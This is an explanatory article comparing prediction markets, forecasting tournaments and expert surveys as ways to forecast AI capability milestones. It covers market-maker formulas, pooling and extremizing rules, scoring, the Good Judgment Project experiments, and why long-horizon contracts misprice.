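# Which aggregation method best forecasts AI capability milestones: prediction markets, forecasting tournaments and expert surveys compared

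## How markets, tournaments and surveys turn many opinions into one forecast

A forecast of an AI capability milestone gives either the probability that AI systems will be able to do a specified task by a certain date, or the date by which that probability reaches a level such as 50%. Milestones range from narrow ones, such as a score on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), to broad ones, such as machines doing every human job better and more cheaply than people. Experts disagree widely about when milestones will be reached, so anyone who wants a single number usually uses an aggregation method, which is a procedure for gathering many opinions and combining them.

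Three methods are in common use. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities, revise them when they like and are scored on accuracy. A forecasting tournament is a prediction poll run as a competition. In an expert survey, specialists answer a questionnaire, once or every few years, usually without being scored or rewarded for accuracy.

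*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to combine opinions. Different people know different things, and pooling their opinions combines that knowledge. Individual judgments are also noisy, and pooling partly cancels independent errors. Pooling still helps when people's errors run in the same direction, but less.

### Markets

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 30 cents, people who think the chance is above 30% have reason to buy, and people who think it is lower have reason to sell. Their trades move the price until nobody sees a bet worth making.

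The older design matches traders through an order book, as a stock exchange does. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, ran such markets with play money. Each trader started with 10,000 dollars and saw the six highest offers to buy and six lowest offers to sell. The last price by midnight was that day's forecast.

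Order books work badly when few people trade, because someone with useful information may find no one to trade with and so never reveal it. Chen and Pennock (2010) add in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that, in theory, fully rational traders should stay out of an auction altogether. Traders can win only from each other, so they should suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows something they don't.

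An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price, so traders don't need to find a partner. Its operator accepts a possible loss as the cost of the information. The standard design is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) starts from a way of paying one forecaster by a score, then extends it to many people through a publicly posted probability that anyone may replace. Once the answer is known, each person who changed the probability collects the score their new number earns and pays the score the old number earns. Because each person covers the score owed to the one before, the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last numbers, however many people made changes in between.

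In practice the program sells shares in "yes" and "no". Write *q* for the number of shares of each kind that traders hold. For a yes/no question whose shares pay 1 dollar, the cost function is

$$C = b \ln\left(e^{q_{yes}/b} + e^{q_{no}/b}\right)$$

A buyer pays the difference between *C* after the purchase and *C* before it. The current price is the rate at which *C* rises with each further share:

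$$\text{price}_{yes} = \frac{e^{q_{yes}/b}}{e^{q_{yes}/b} + e^{q_{no}/b}}$$

The constant *b* sets how hard the price is to move. The Good Judgment Project fixed it at 250, with shares that paid 100 dollars. In a market that opens at 50 dollars, buying 100 "yes" shares then raises the price to 59.87, at an average of about 55 dollars a share. With *b* at 50, the same order would raise it to about 88. Chen and Pennock call the choice of *b* "more art than science", since a handful of trades swings the price if *b* is too small and heavy trading barely moves it if *b* is too large.

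If all outcomes open at the same price, the operator can lose at most *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes, or roughly 17,300 dollars of play money in a Good Judgment Project yes/no market. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, derives the exact loss as *b* times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the closing and opening prices of the outcome that happened. The operator therefore loses money when trading moves the price towards the truth and makes money when it moves the price away. Newer designs include the constant-product market maker, which keeps the product of its reserves of "yes" and "no" shares constant, but *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) still treats the LMSR as an important benchmark.

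Under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a risk-neutral trader who expects to trade only once does best by moving the price to their own probability. A trader who can return later may do better by first moving the price to mislead others, then profiting by correcting it.

### Polls and surveys

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities instead of trading, and a formula combines them. The Good Judgment Project's polls kept questions open for weeks or months, and forecasters could update at any time. The organisers carried each person's latest forecast forward until it was updated and averaged the daily scores, which rewarded people for being right early. For the days before someone's first forecast, the organisers gave that person the average score of the active forecasters.

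Metaculus, a public forecasting site with many questions about AI, also belongs in this family. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market. Its users submit probabilities, and its scoring is designed to reward them most for submitting what they truly believe.

Surveys require much less effort from each participant. The best-known one in this field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents did not have to revise their answers as news came out. Half of them gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within each of three fixed periods, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90% (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Each answer is therefore three points, and analysts must fit a curve through them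 before they can pool the answers.

### The pooling rules

The simplest rule for *N* forecasts is the mean:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The median is the middle forecast when all of them stand in order. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. It turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20% becomes 1 to 4 or 0.25. It multiplies the *N* odds together, takes the *N*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

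$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/N}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing, and many papers use that name.

These rules differ most when someone gives a very low or very high probability. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The means are 5.5% and 5.05%, so a tenfold change in one expert's forecast barely changes the mean. The geometric means of odds are about 3.2% and 1.0%. That greater sensitivity is useful if the expert who said 0.1% had good reason to. But a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0% too, whatever the other forecasts are. So many of the curves fitted to the survey's answers are at 0 or 1 that Adamczewski cannot use the rule there without first trimming them, and the choice of where to trim greatly changes the result.

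The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a case in principle for the plain mean. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, and the three add up to 97.5%. The mean gives each event a third, so they correctly add up to 100%. The mean is also the right answer if one expert in the group has all the relevant information and nobody can tell which. That seems to describe some disputes about AI well and others poorly. Commenters on the essay replied that testing is needed to find out which rule works better on real questions.

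Any of these rules can give some people more say than others. For the mean, the weighted version is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i p_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

The obvious way to weight forecasters is by track record. In the last season of the IARPA tournament, the Good Judgment Project gave the most accurate member of its ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the member with median accuracy. Forecasts can also be weighted by recency. For the same teams, the project's algorithm used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question. Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median as its "community prediction". It has also published a "Metaculus prediction", which it says weights people by past performance and then extremizes the result.

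Survey respondents seldom have a track record, so weighting their forecasts requires a proxy for past accuracy. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) tried many proxies in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, including quiz scores, how narrow a range people gave around their best guess, how far they changed their estimates after discussion, and how many distinct reasons they gave. Most of the resulting combined forecasts performed similarly.

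Extremizing is the last adjustment. It pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by this formula:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,a}}{\bar{p}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{p})^{a}}$$

The formula raises the odds to the power *a*. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger one pushes it towards 0 or 1. The Good Judgment Project used 1.5 for its ordinary teams and 1.32 for its best forecasters. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built this adjustment into an aggregator with one adjustable parameter in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*.

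*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why it can be right to report more confidence than the average participant has. The first reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so random error near either end has more room to go towards the middle, and it pulls the mean that way. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the mean of log odds. The second reason affects all three rules. Each forecaster is cautious because of what they personally don't know, but the group as a whole knows more. If ten people each say 60%, each based on a different piece of evidence, someone who had seen all ten pieces could be considerably more confident than 60%.

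The argument for extremizing assumes that forecasters have different evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it, so that the best pooled forecast is less extreme than the average. The paper notes that real experts often share models and training. Forecasters of AI progress mostly read the same papers, announcements and benchmark results, which is at least a reason to be cautious about applying extremizing exponents tuned on geopolitical questions to their forecasts.

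Lichtendahl and colleagues also measure a forecast's extremity from the base rate instead of from 50%. The base rate is the probability that everyone would give before looking at the particular case. Rain falls in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score for a yes/no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Many papers, including the Good Judgment Project's, add the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes". This doubles every score, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5 and the worst possible score is 2.

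The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and values closer to zero are better. It penalizes misplaced certainty far more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. The LMSR is the market version of this score.

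Both scores are proper, which means that people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. Suppose a person believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*. The expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The reported probability *r* affects only the last term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 10%. Many other natural-looking scores don't reward honesty this way. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the same person would expect 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%. Even the squared penalty encourages honesty only in people who want a good expected score. Someone who cares only about finishing first on a leaderboard may prefer a riskier forecast.

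Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, four in five occur. To measure it, Hanea and colleagues sort forecasts into bins and compare each bin's stated probability with the share of its events that came true:

$$\text{calibration error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k} c_k (p_k - s_k)^2$$

where *C* is the total number of events, bin *k* holds *c* of them, *p* is its stated probability and *s* the share that occurred. A forecaster can be well calibrated and useless, by giving every question the base rate. Calibration also takes many settled questions to measure, and AI milestones do not come in hundreds.

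A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date its question settles. The median question in the IARPA tournament was open for 82 days. Most scored AI forecasts had horizons of one to three years, so beliefs about accuracy at ten or twenty years are extrapolated from much shorter horizons.

### Five forecasts of one milestone

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI milestone by some date at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The mean is 27% and the median is 20%. The corresponding odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 2.333. Their product is 0.00146, and its fifth root, the geometric mean of the odds, is 0.271, which is a probability of about 21%. Extremizing these odds by raising them to the power of 1.5 gives 0.141, or about 12%.

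| Pooling rule | Pooled forecast | Brier score if reached | Brier score if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 12% | 0.77 | 0.02 |

The extremized forecast does best and the mean worst if the date passes without the milestone, and the order reverses completely if the milestone arrives. Extremizing pushes the forecast further in the direction the crowd leans, here towards "no", so it adds to the error when the crowd leans the wrong way. The median also does badly if the milestone arrives, because it resists the pull of the person who said 70%, who was closest. Hanea and colleagues point out that this resistance to outliers is an advantage only when the outliers are wrong.

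One outcome cannot show which rule is better. Over many questions with forecasts like these, extremizing improves the average Brier score if fewer than about 17% of the milestones arrive (the midpoint between 12% and 21%) and worsens it if more do. In a field where forecasters have tended to expect progress too late, more than 17% would arrive, so extremizing would worsen the score.

The starting point matters as much as the exponent. If milestones of this kind have a base rate of 10%, a pooled forecast of 21% leans towards "yes". Stretching its distance from that base rate by the same factor of 1.5, in log odds, raises the forecast to about 30%, whereas the usual formula, which measures distance from 50%, lowered it to 12%. Forecasters can look up the base rate for rain in Phoenix, but there is no recorded base rate for an unprecedented AI capability.

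### Participants, incentives and arithmetic

One method may forecast better than another because of who took part, how the organisers rewarded them, or how their answers were combined into one number. Comparisons often don't separate these causes. A survey of AI researchers and a tournament of superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) differ in all three, so a gap between their forecasts does not show that scoring people makes them more accurate, or that specialists are worse at forecasting.

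In a prediction market, good traders earn money and with it more influence on later prices, as Pavel Atanasov explains in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*; organisers of a poll have to calculate an equivalent weight for each person, which they could do after about twenty questions. But a poll keeps every individual forecast, so an analyst can pool the answers again by another rule, which a market price alone doesn't allow.

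Careful studies vary one element at a time. For the final season of the IARPA tournament, Atanasov and colleagues compared four groups: 122 top forecasters in an LMSR market, 139 top forecasters in team polls, and about 400 ordinary participants in each system. But most of the top forecasters had chosen their system or stayed in the type they had used before, so only the comparison between ordinary participants is close to a randomised test.

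The formula used to combine forecasts can by itself determine which method is more accurate. An earlier experiment, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets, where they were ranked by earnings, or to polls, where they were ranked by Brier score. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts, but less accurate than the poll forecasts combined with statistical weighting and extremizing.

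## The experiment that set markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment covering 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, each season lasted ten months and had three groups: traders in a market, people who gave probabilities on their own, and people who gave them in teams of up to 15. After each season the researchers moved the most accurate forecasters, about 2%, into a separate group and recruited newcomers, so the experiment compared crowds without superforecasters.

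The market price beat the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. Only the team polls overtook it, after weighting and extremizing. In Scientific American, Atanasov put the improvement at 10–20% less error.

Teamwork may explain some of that lead. Team members could share news and argue about the odds, while the traders had no teams, as the forum post *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* points out. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in teams were more accurate than people working alone in all four years of the tournament.

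### Asking traders what they believed

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) got around this problem in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by taking both kinds of forecast from the same people. In the second of two seasons, the market's 535 active traders had to state a probability from 0 to 100 before each order went through. They saw the same prices when they stated it as when they traded. The study covers about 37,000 completed trades on 113 yes/no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. Anyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, however well they did, and the project offered no reward for stating beliefs accurately.

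The traders seem to have taken the extra question seriously anyway. Only 16% of orders implied an expected loss, such as paying $65 for a $100 share in an event the buyer thought 45% likely. Among traders who traded on at least 25 events, those with more accurate beliefs tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55).

The researchers set the parameters of their pooling algorithm with an earlier year's data, so they could not tune it to these questions. At any time it used only the most recent 20% of stated beliefs. It gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on their accuracy on questions already settled, then raised that weight to the fourth power. The best forecaster could count 10,000 times as much as the worst, and about 11 times as much as someone with an initial weight halfway between. Finally, it extremized the combined forecast with an exponent of 2, which turns 70% into 84%.

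The scores below are on the doubled Brier scale, where 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 | |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 | 0.034 |
| Track-record weights added | 0.217 | 0.032 |
| Extremizing added | 0.210 | 0.007 |
| Market price | 0.227 | |
| Average of market price and fully pooled beliefs | 0.210 | |

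Dropping stale forecasts and weighting by track record each gave nearly half of the improvement, and extremizing gave the remaining tenth or so. These shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers added the steps. A crowd already weighted towards its best members may need less extremizing.

The pooled beliefs' final lead over the market is small. Their score of 0.210 is about 7% below the market's 0.227 (the paper reports 12%, which doesn't follow from its own scores). That is roughly the difference between assigning the right answer a probability of 67.6% and assigning it 66.3%, and with 113 questions it could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the price with the pooled beliefs also scored 0.210, but the average beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of questions, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004). If the market had pooled its traders' information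 perfectly, adding their stated beliefs would not have improved on the price.

In the project, the more evidence a group's members shared, the less extremizing their forecasts needed. Mellers and colleagues found that large crowds of independent forecasters needed a lot, ordinary teams needed less because their members had talked to each other, and teams of superforecasters needed none. Atanasov and colleagues still mildly extremized their best forecasters' predictions in their 2024 study, *Crowd Prediction Systems*. The evidence on market prices conflicts. Dana and colleagues found that extremizing did not improve them, but according to Robin Hanson's summary in *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, the 2024 study found that it did.

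### Early and late in a question's life

In the 2017 experiment the polls had their biggest advantage at the beginning of long questions. Dana and colleagues saw the same pattern and measured it. For each day of each question they subtracted the Brier score of the pooled beliefs from that of the price, and fitted

$$\text{gap} = -0.042 + 0.197 \times \text{spread} + 0.014 \times \text{months left}$$

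A positive gap means the market did worse. The spread is the distance between the best buying and selling prices, as a fraction of the full payout, and it widens when few people are trading. With no spread, the fitted line puts the price ahead in the last three months before a question settles and the pooled beliefs ahead before then. With a spread of ten cents on the dollar, the price is ahead only in about the last seven weeks.

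One possible reason for the early advantage of stated beliefs is that traders dislike tying up money in long contracts, which would distort early prices and make them badly calibrated. To check, the researchers split each question's duration in half. In the first half, the price scored 0.271 and the pooled beliefs 0.232. Most of that gap came from discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't, and little came from calibration. Another possible reason is that informed traders placed orders that nobody matched, so their knowledge never reached the price. But including the beliefs behind those orders did not improve the pooled forecast. The study therefore leaves the early advantage unexplained.

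In the second half, the market price was slightly more accurate than the pooled beliefs, at 0.185 against 0.191. By then the pooled beliefs had become overconfident, and their calibration error had risen from 0.014 to 0.031. The fixed exponent of 2 may have been too high for that stage, though the researchers did not test this.

Markets did worse on distant questions, but "distant" here means several months away. Extending the fitted line to two years would give a gap of 0.29 even with no spread. That is larger than the market's average score, so the line can't be used for horizons that long.

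An older result from elections seems to contradict the pattern, but it compared markets with opinion polls, not prediction polls. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2008 comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money market on US elections, with 964 opinion polls. The markets were significantly more accurate more than 100 days before the vote. Opinion polls record how people would vote now, whereas prediction polls collect forecasts of what will happen, so this result does not mean that a market would beat a scored and weighted crowd of forecasters.

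### Choosing people and choosing a mechanism

*Crowd Prediction Systems* compared small elite crowds with large ordinary ones in both markets and polls. By Hanson's account, selecting the most accurate 2% of participants in one year and using only their forecasts in later years improved accuracy by about 14–18%. A market run by an LMSR market maker did about as well as polls with the full pooling algorithm. It also did better than a market with an order book, mainly on questions with few traders. All the markets in the 2017 experiment used order books, which probably explains some of their deficit against the polls.

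For a manager who can run either a good market or a good poll, then, whom they recruit matters far more than which method they use. The researchers picked the elite forecasters on one season's questions and scored them on later ones, so luck doesn't explain their advantage. Picking them by their market earnings worked as well as picking them by their Brier scores in a poll.

The 14–18% reflects more than individual talent, because the elite forecasters also had more practice and, in the polls, worked with each other. *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* describes evidence that teams of top forecasters did better than expected from their members' individual records. These teams wrote longer explanations, and more of their members joined the discussion.

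Mellers and colleagues found that the more accurate forecasters had better inductive and numerical reasoning, knew more about politics and were more willing to consider views they disagreed with. Atanasov adds that they changed their forecasts often and in small steps. People who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated their expertise modestly.

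A statistical model of the tournament divided each improvement in accuracy into less bias, more information and less noise (random scatter in people's forecasts). The researchers had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias, and elite teams to gain partly by finding better information. But more than half of the benefit of training, of teamwork and of elite selection came from less noise. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI, since consistency seems more likely to carry over to a new subject than knowledge of Syria or North Korea, but that is a guess because all the data are geopolitical.

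Penn Today also reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. This well-known figure is a poor measure of how much selecting the best forecasters improves accuracy. The intelligence analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, while the Good Judgment Project pooled its forecasters' poll responses statistically, so the pooling algorithm probably accounts for part of the difference.

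Some people in this debate have a stake in it. Hanson invented the LMSR and belonged to a rival team in the tournament. A commenter on his essay noted that Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2024 study, founded a company that sells forecasting services.

### The case for markets

The usual argument for markets is that they give traders a financial incentive to be well informed. The Good Judgment Project's markets tested a weak version of this, with play money and a few hundred traders. Atanasov himself wrote in Scientific American that real money and thousands of traders might improve market performance.

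Dana and colleagues reply that play-money markets have matched real-money ones elsewhere, and that the beliefs people reported without reward in their own study were at least as accurate as the market prices. But their volunteers were unusually willing, having completed about two hours of tests to take part, and 70% had some postgraduate education. They also had no reason to misstate their beliefs, while employees of an AI company might well have a reason to do so when forecasting its next model.

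Incentives also work well only if traders bet heavily when they know more than others and lightly when they don't. Atanasov found that traders often misjudge when they have this advantage. The ten most active of the 535 traders placed about a third of all orders, so a few people's misjudgments could affect many prices. Market designers see this concentration as a strength because it gives accurate traders more influence.

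Prices also update continuously, which is a much better argument for markets over surveys that go out every few years than over prediction polls. The price's advantage close to settlement is consistent with a benefit from continuous updating. But people in a prediction poll can update too, and keeping only their recent forecasts produced nearly half of the algorithm's improvement.

Markets also need no data on past questions, whereas the polls' algorithm does. Without such data, markets tend to forecast better. *Predicting replicability* analyses projects in which researchers forecast whether published findings would hold up when the study was repeated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean of the survey answers missed the outcome by 0.42 on average. Converting each answer to yes or no and taking the share of yeses, a crude way to extremize, reduced the error to 0.39. The final market price was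 more accurate still. Neither survey formula weighted people by past accuracy, so the result agrees with the 2017 experiment, where prices also beat the simple mean.

In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), however, Goel and colleagues found that betting markets had only a tiny edge over opinion polls across thousands of American football games. Dana and colleagues caution that football fans see the betting odds constantly, so their opinions may partly copy the market. Goel and colleagues also found that statistical models with two or three parameters came close to the markets' accuracy in several fields. Anyone who wants to credit a crowd with insight into AI progress should therefore first compare its forecasts with a simple trend extrapolation.

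Hanson defends open markets on different grounds. He accepts that an elite crowd makes sense for a manager who has 150 questions, four years and trusted subordinates to choose the forecasters. But he worries about public questions of law, policy and science, where interest groups would put pressure on whoever decides which forecasters count as elite, a role that open markets don't have. The same concern applies to forecasts of AI milestones, because they can affect regulation and investment.

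### From months to years

The algorithm that put the polls ahead depended on many questions settling within months, and too few AI milestone questions settle that quickly. One of its three steps, keeping only recent forecasts, requires no settled questions, just people who keep updating. Weighting forecasters by track record takes about twenty settled questions per person. Extremizing needs an exponent, which the project chose using results from a previous year.

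A poll on AI may be limited to the step that needs no settled questions. On Dana and colleagues' questions, a poll using only that step would have scored 0.249, worse than the market's 0.227. A prediction poll without track records could therefore easily be less accurate than a market. Slow settlement would also hurt the market, because it relies on contracts paying out to give skilled people more influence. Traders can profit earlier by selling after a price has moved, but that rewards them for guessing what other traders will do. None of the three studies shows how accurate a market is when its contracts take years to settle.

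Organisers can get around the shortage by using forecasters' track records from another subject. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes nearly the same algorithm, but with the most recent 30% of forecasts instead of 20%. The algorithm's use in both fields does not show that forecasters who do well in one will do well in the other. The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts provides some evidence on whether skill at geopolitics carries over to AI.

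Another option is to identify good forecasters before any questions resolve. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which the people closest to the crowd's pooled forecast were often among the most accurate. This is riskier for AI because, if most of the crowd expects a milestone later than it arrives, the method gives the most weight to people who share the error.

Extremizing is the hardest step to apply to AI forecasts. In Dana and colleagues' study, early forecasts from both methods overestimated how often the geopolitical questions would resolve "yes". Events priced between 41% and 50%, for instance, happened only about a quarter of the time. Lowering probabilities that are already below 50% helps with questions like these. But forecasters have tended to expect AI progress too late, and an exponent of 2 would lower a pooled forecast of 20% to 6%, which could worsen that error. Mellers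 and colleagues warn that extremizing can greatly reduce accuracy in fields where rare, very large events matter most and the historical record understates their risk.

The polls' advantage grew at longer range and might still hold over several years, but it came from an algorithm that used all three steps. Asking traders to state their beliefs is easier, because it requires only one extra question per trade. Stated beliefs help most early in a question. In a simulation by Dana and colleagues, averaging beliefs with prices only during the first 30 days of each question lowered the score from 0.227 to 0.218, more than half of the improvement from averaging them throughout.

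## Market prices on questions that take years to settle

In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a test of crowd forecasts far larger than the IARPA tournament. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected about a million settled contracts and questions (1,014,122 forecasts) from four platforms. Kalshi and Polymarket take real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus is a prediction poll. The data span ten years and 12 domains, including elections, geopolitics and technology, with forecast horizons from a few hours to several years, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

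Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, across platforms and in many domains (abstract reproduced in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*). But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections.

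The technology result may not conflict with the tendency of forecasters to expect AI progress too late. A technology category probably includes many product launches and company announcements, which often miss their dates. If most of its events are unlikely to happen by the deadline, anything that pulls prices towards 50% will make them too high on average. The finding is about technology as a whole, so it is a poor reason to adjust the price of every AI contract downwards.

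*The knowability of the future*, the preprint of the study, emphasises that calibration "emerges early". NEWSru.co.il reports that the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's term, and that later gains came mostly from better discrimination. But a quarter of the term is two days for an eight-day contract and a year for a four-year one. Short contracts also probably dominate the pool. Three quarters of the 210,608 Kalshi contracts that Le (2026) counts in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* concern sports, cryptocurrency prices or the weather.

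Long contracts are also hard to evaluate because researchers can score only those that have settled. A contract on whether something will happen by 2030 can usually settle before then only if it happens. Unless researchers correct for this, their sample of long contracts will include too many milestones that arrived early.

*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares forecasts by Brier score rather than calibration, because even useless forecasts can be well calibrated. Market prices consistently scored better than the other forecasts, except in sports, where the competing forecasts came from other betting markets.

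*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a forum essay interested in AI forecasts, applies a similar test. It measures how far a price improves on the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the price}}{\text{Brier score of the base rate}}$$

Manifold markets that would take a year to settle had essentially no skill a few days after opening. They gained skill later, so the events were predictable in principle. An early price can be well calibrated and still be no more informative than the base rate.

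### Why long contracts misprice

A trader who buys a long contract on a platform that pays no interest gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose that is 4% a year, and a contract pays $1 in ten years if an AI milestone has arrived by then. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents today, so someone who thinks the milestone has a 50% chance should pay at most about 34 cents for either "yes" or "no". "No" costs 34 cents or less only when "yes" costs 66 cents or more. This person therefore buys neither side while "yes" is priced between about 34 and 66 cents, and the price can drift across that range.

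In general, let *d* be today's value of a dollar due at settlement and *q* the trader's probability. Someone who plans to hold the contract until it settles has no reason to buy either side while

$$qd < \text{price}_{yes} < 1-(1-q)d$$

The range is 1 − *d* wide, whatever the trader believes. At 4% interest, the range is about 0.3 cents wide for a contract that settles in one month, 4 cents for one year, 18 cents for five years and 32 cents for ten years.

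The range's position depends on the belief. For someone who gives the milestone a 5% chance, the ten-year range runs from about 3 to 36 cents. At a price of 30 cents, they think "yes" costs six times what it should, but they expect to earn more by leaving their money in the bank than by buying "no". The range for a very likely event stretches downwards in the same way. Prices therefore tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias.

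Traders can sell before settlement, but the next buyer faces the same problem for the remaining time. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* describes the theoretical prediction that people in long-horizon markets should trade less and commit a smaller share of their wealth, and that the bid-ask spread should widen.

Traders may also doubt that they will be paid. A 2% yearly risk that the platform closes and keeps their money has about the same effect as another 2% of interest.

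A contract on transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) has a problem of its own, because "yes" pays only in a world where such AI exists. Suppose a dollar there is worth a fraction *v* of a dollar in the world where "no" pays. Leaving interest aside, a trader who gives the event a probability *q* would be willing to buy "yes" up to a price of

$$\frac{qv}{qv+(1-q)}$$

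With *q* at 50%, the price is 33 cents if *v* is one half and 9 cents if *v* is one tenth. If the event is human extinction, *v* is zero and "yes" is worthless at any probability. The price can also be too high, because someone who expects AI to take their job may value the payout more than an ordinary dollar and pay extra for it, as people do for insurance. Contracts on benchmark scores largely avoid this problem, since a dollar buys about the same whichever way they settle.

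### What prices look like a month or more from settlement

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) predicted the bias from a model and then looked for it in a large set of transaction prices. They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry but significantly biased for more distant events.

The newer markets have a similar pattern. Le analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each domain and time to settlement he fitted

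$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the price and *P* the probability that the event happens. When *a* is close to zero, *b* is the exponent that extremizing would need to turn the price into a calibrated forecast. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before. With a slope of 1.32 and no other bias, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a price of 70 cents to about 75%. On Kalshi, the slopes differ a lot between domains.

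| Domain | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Lost interest is too small to explain most of this bias. At 4% a year over three months, the range of prices at which nobody gains by trading is only one cent wide. But based on the slope alone, a sports contract priced at 70 cents over a month before settlement had a probability of about 81%. Le mentions other explanations for the bias, including attitudes to risk, misjudged probabilities and differences in what traders know. Paying interest on positions would not remove any of these.

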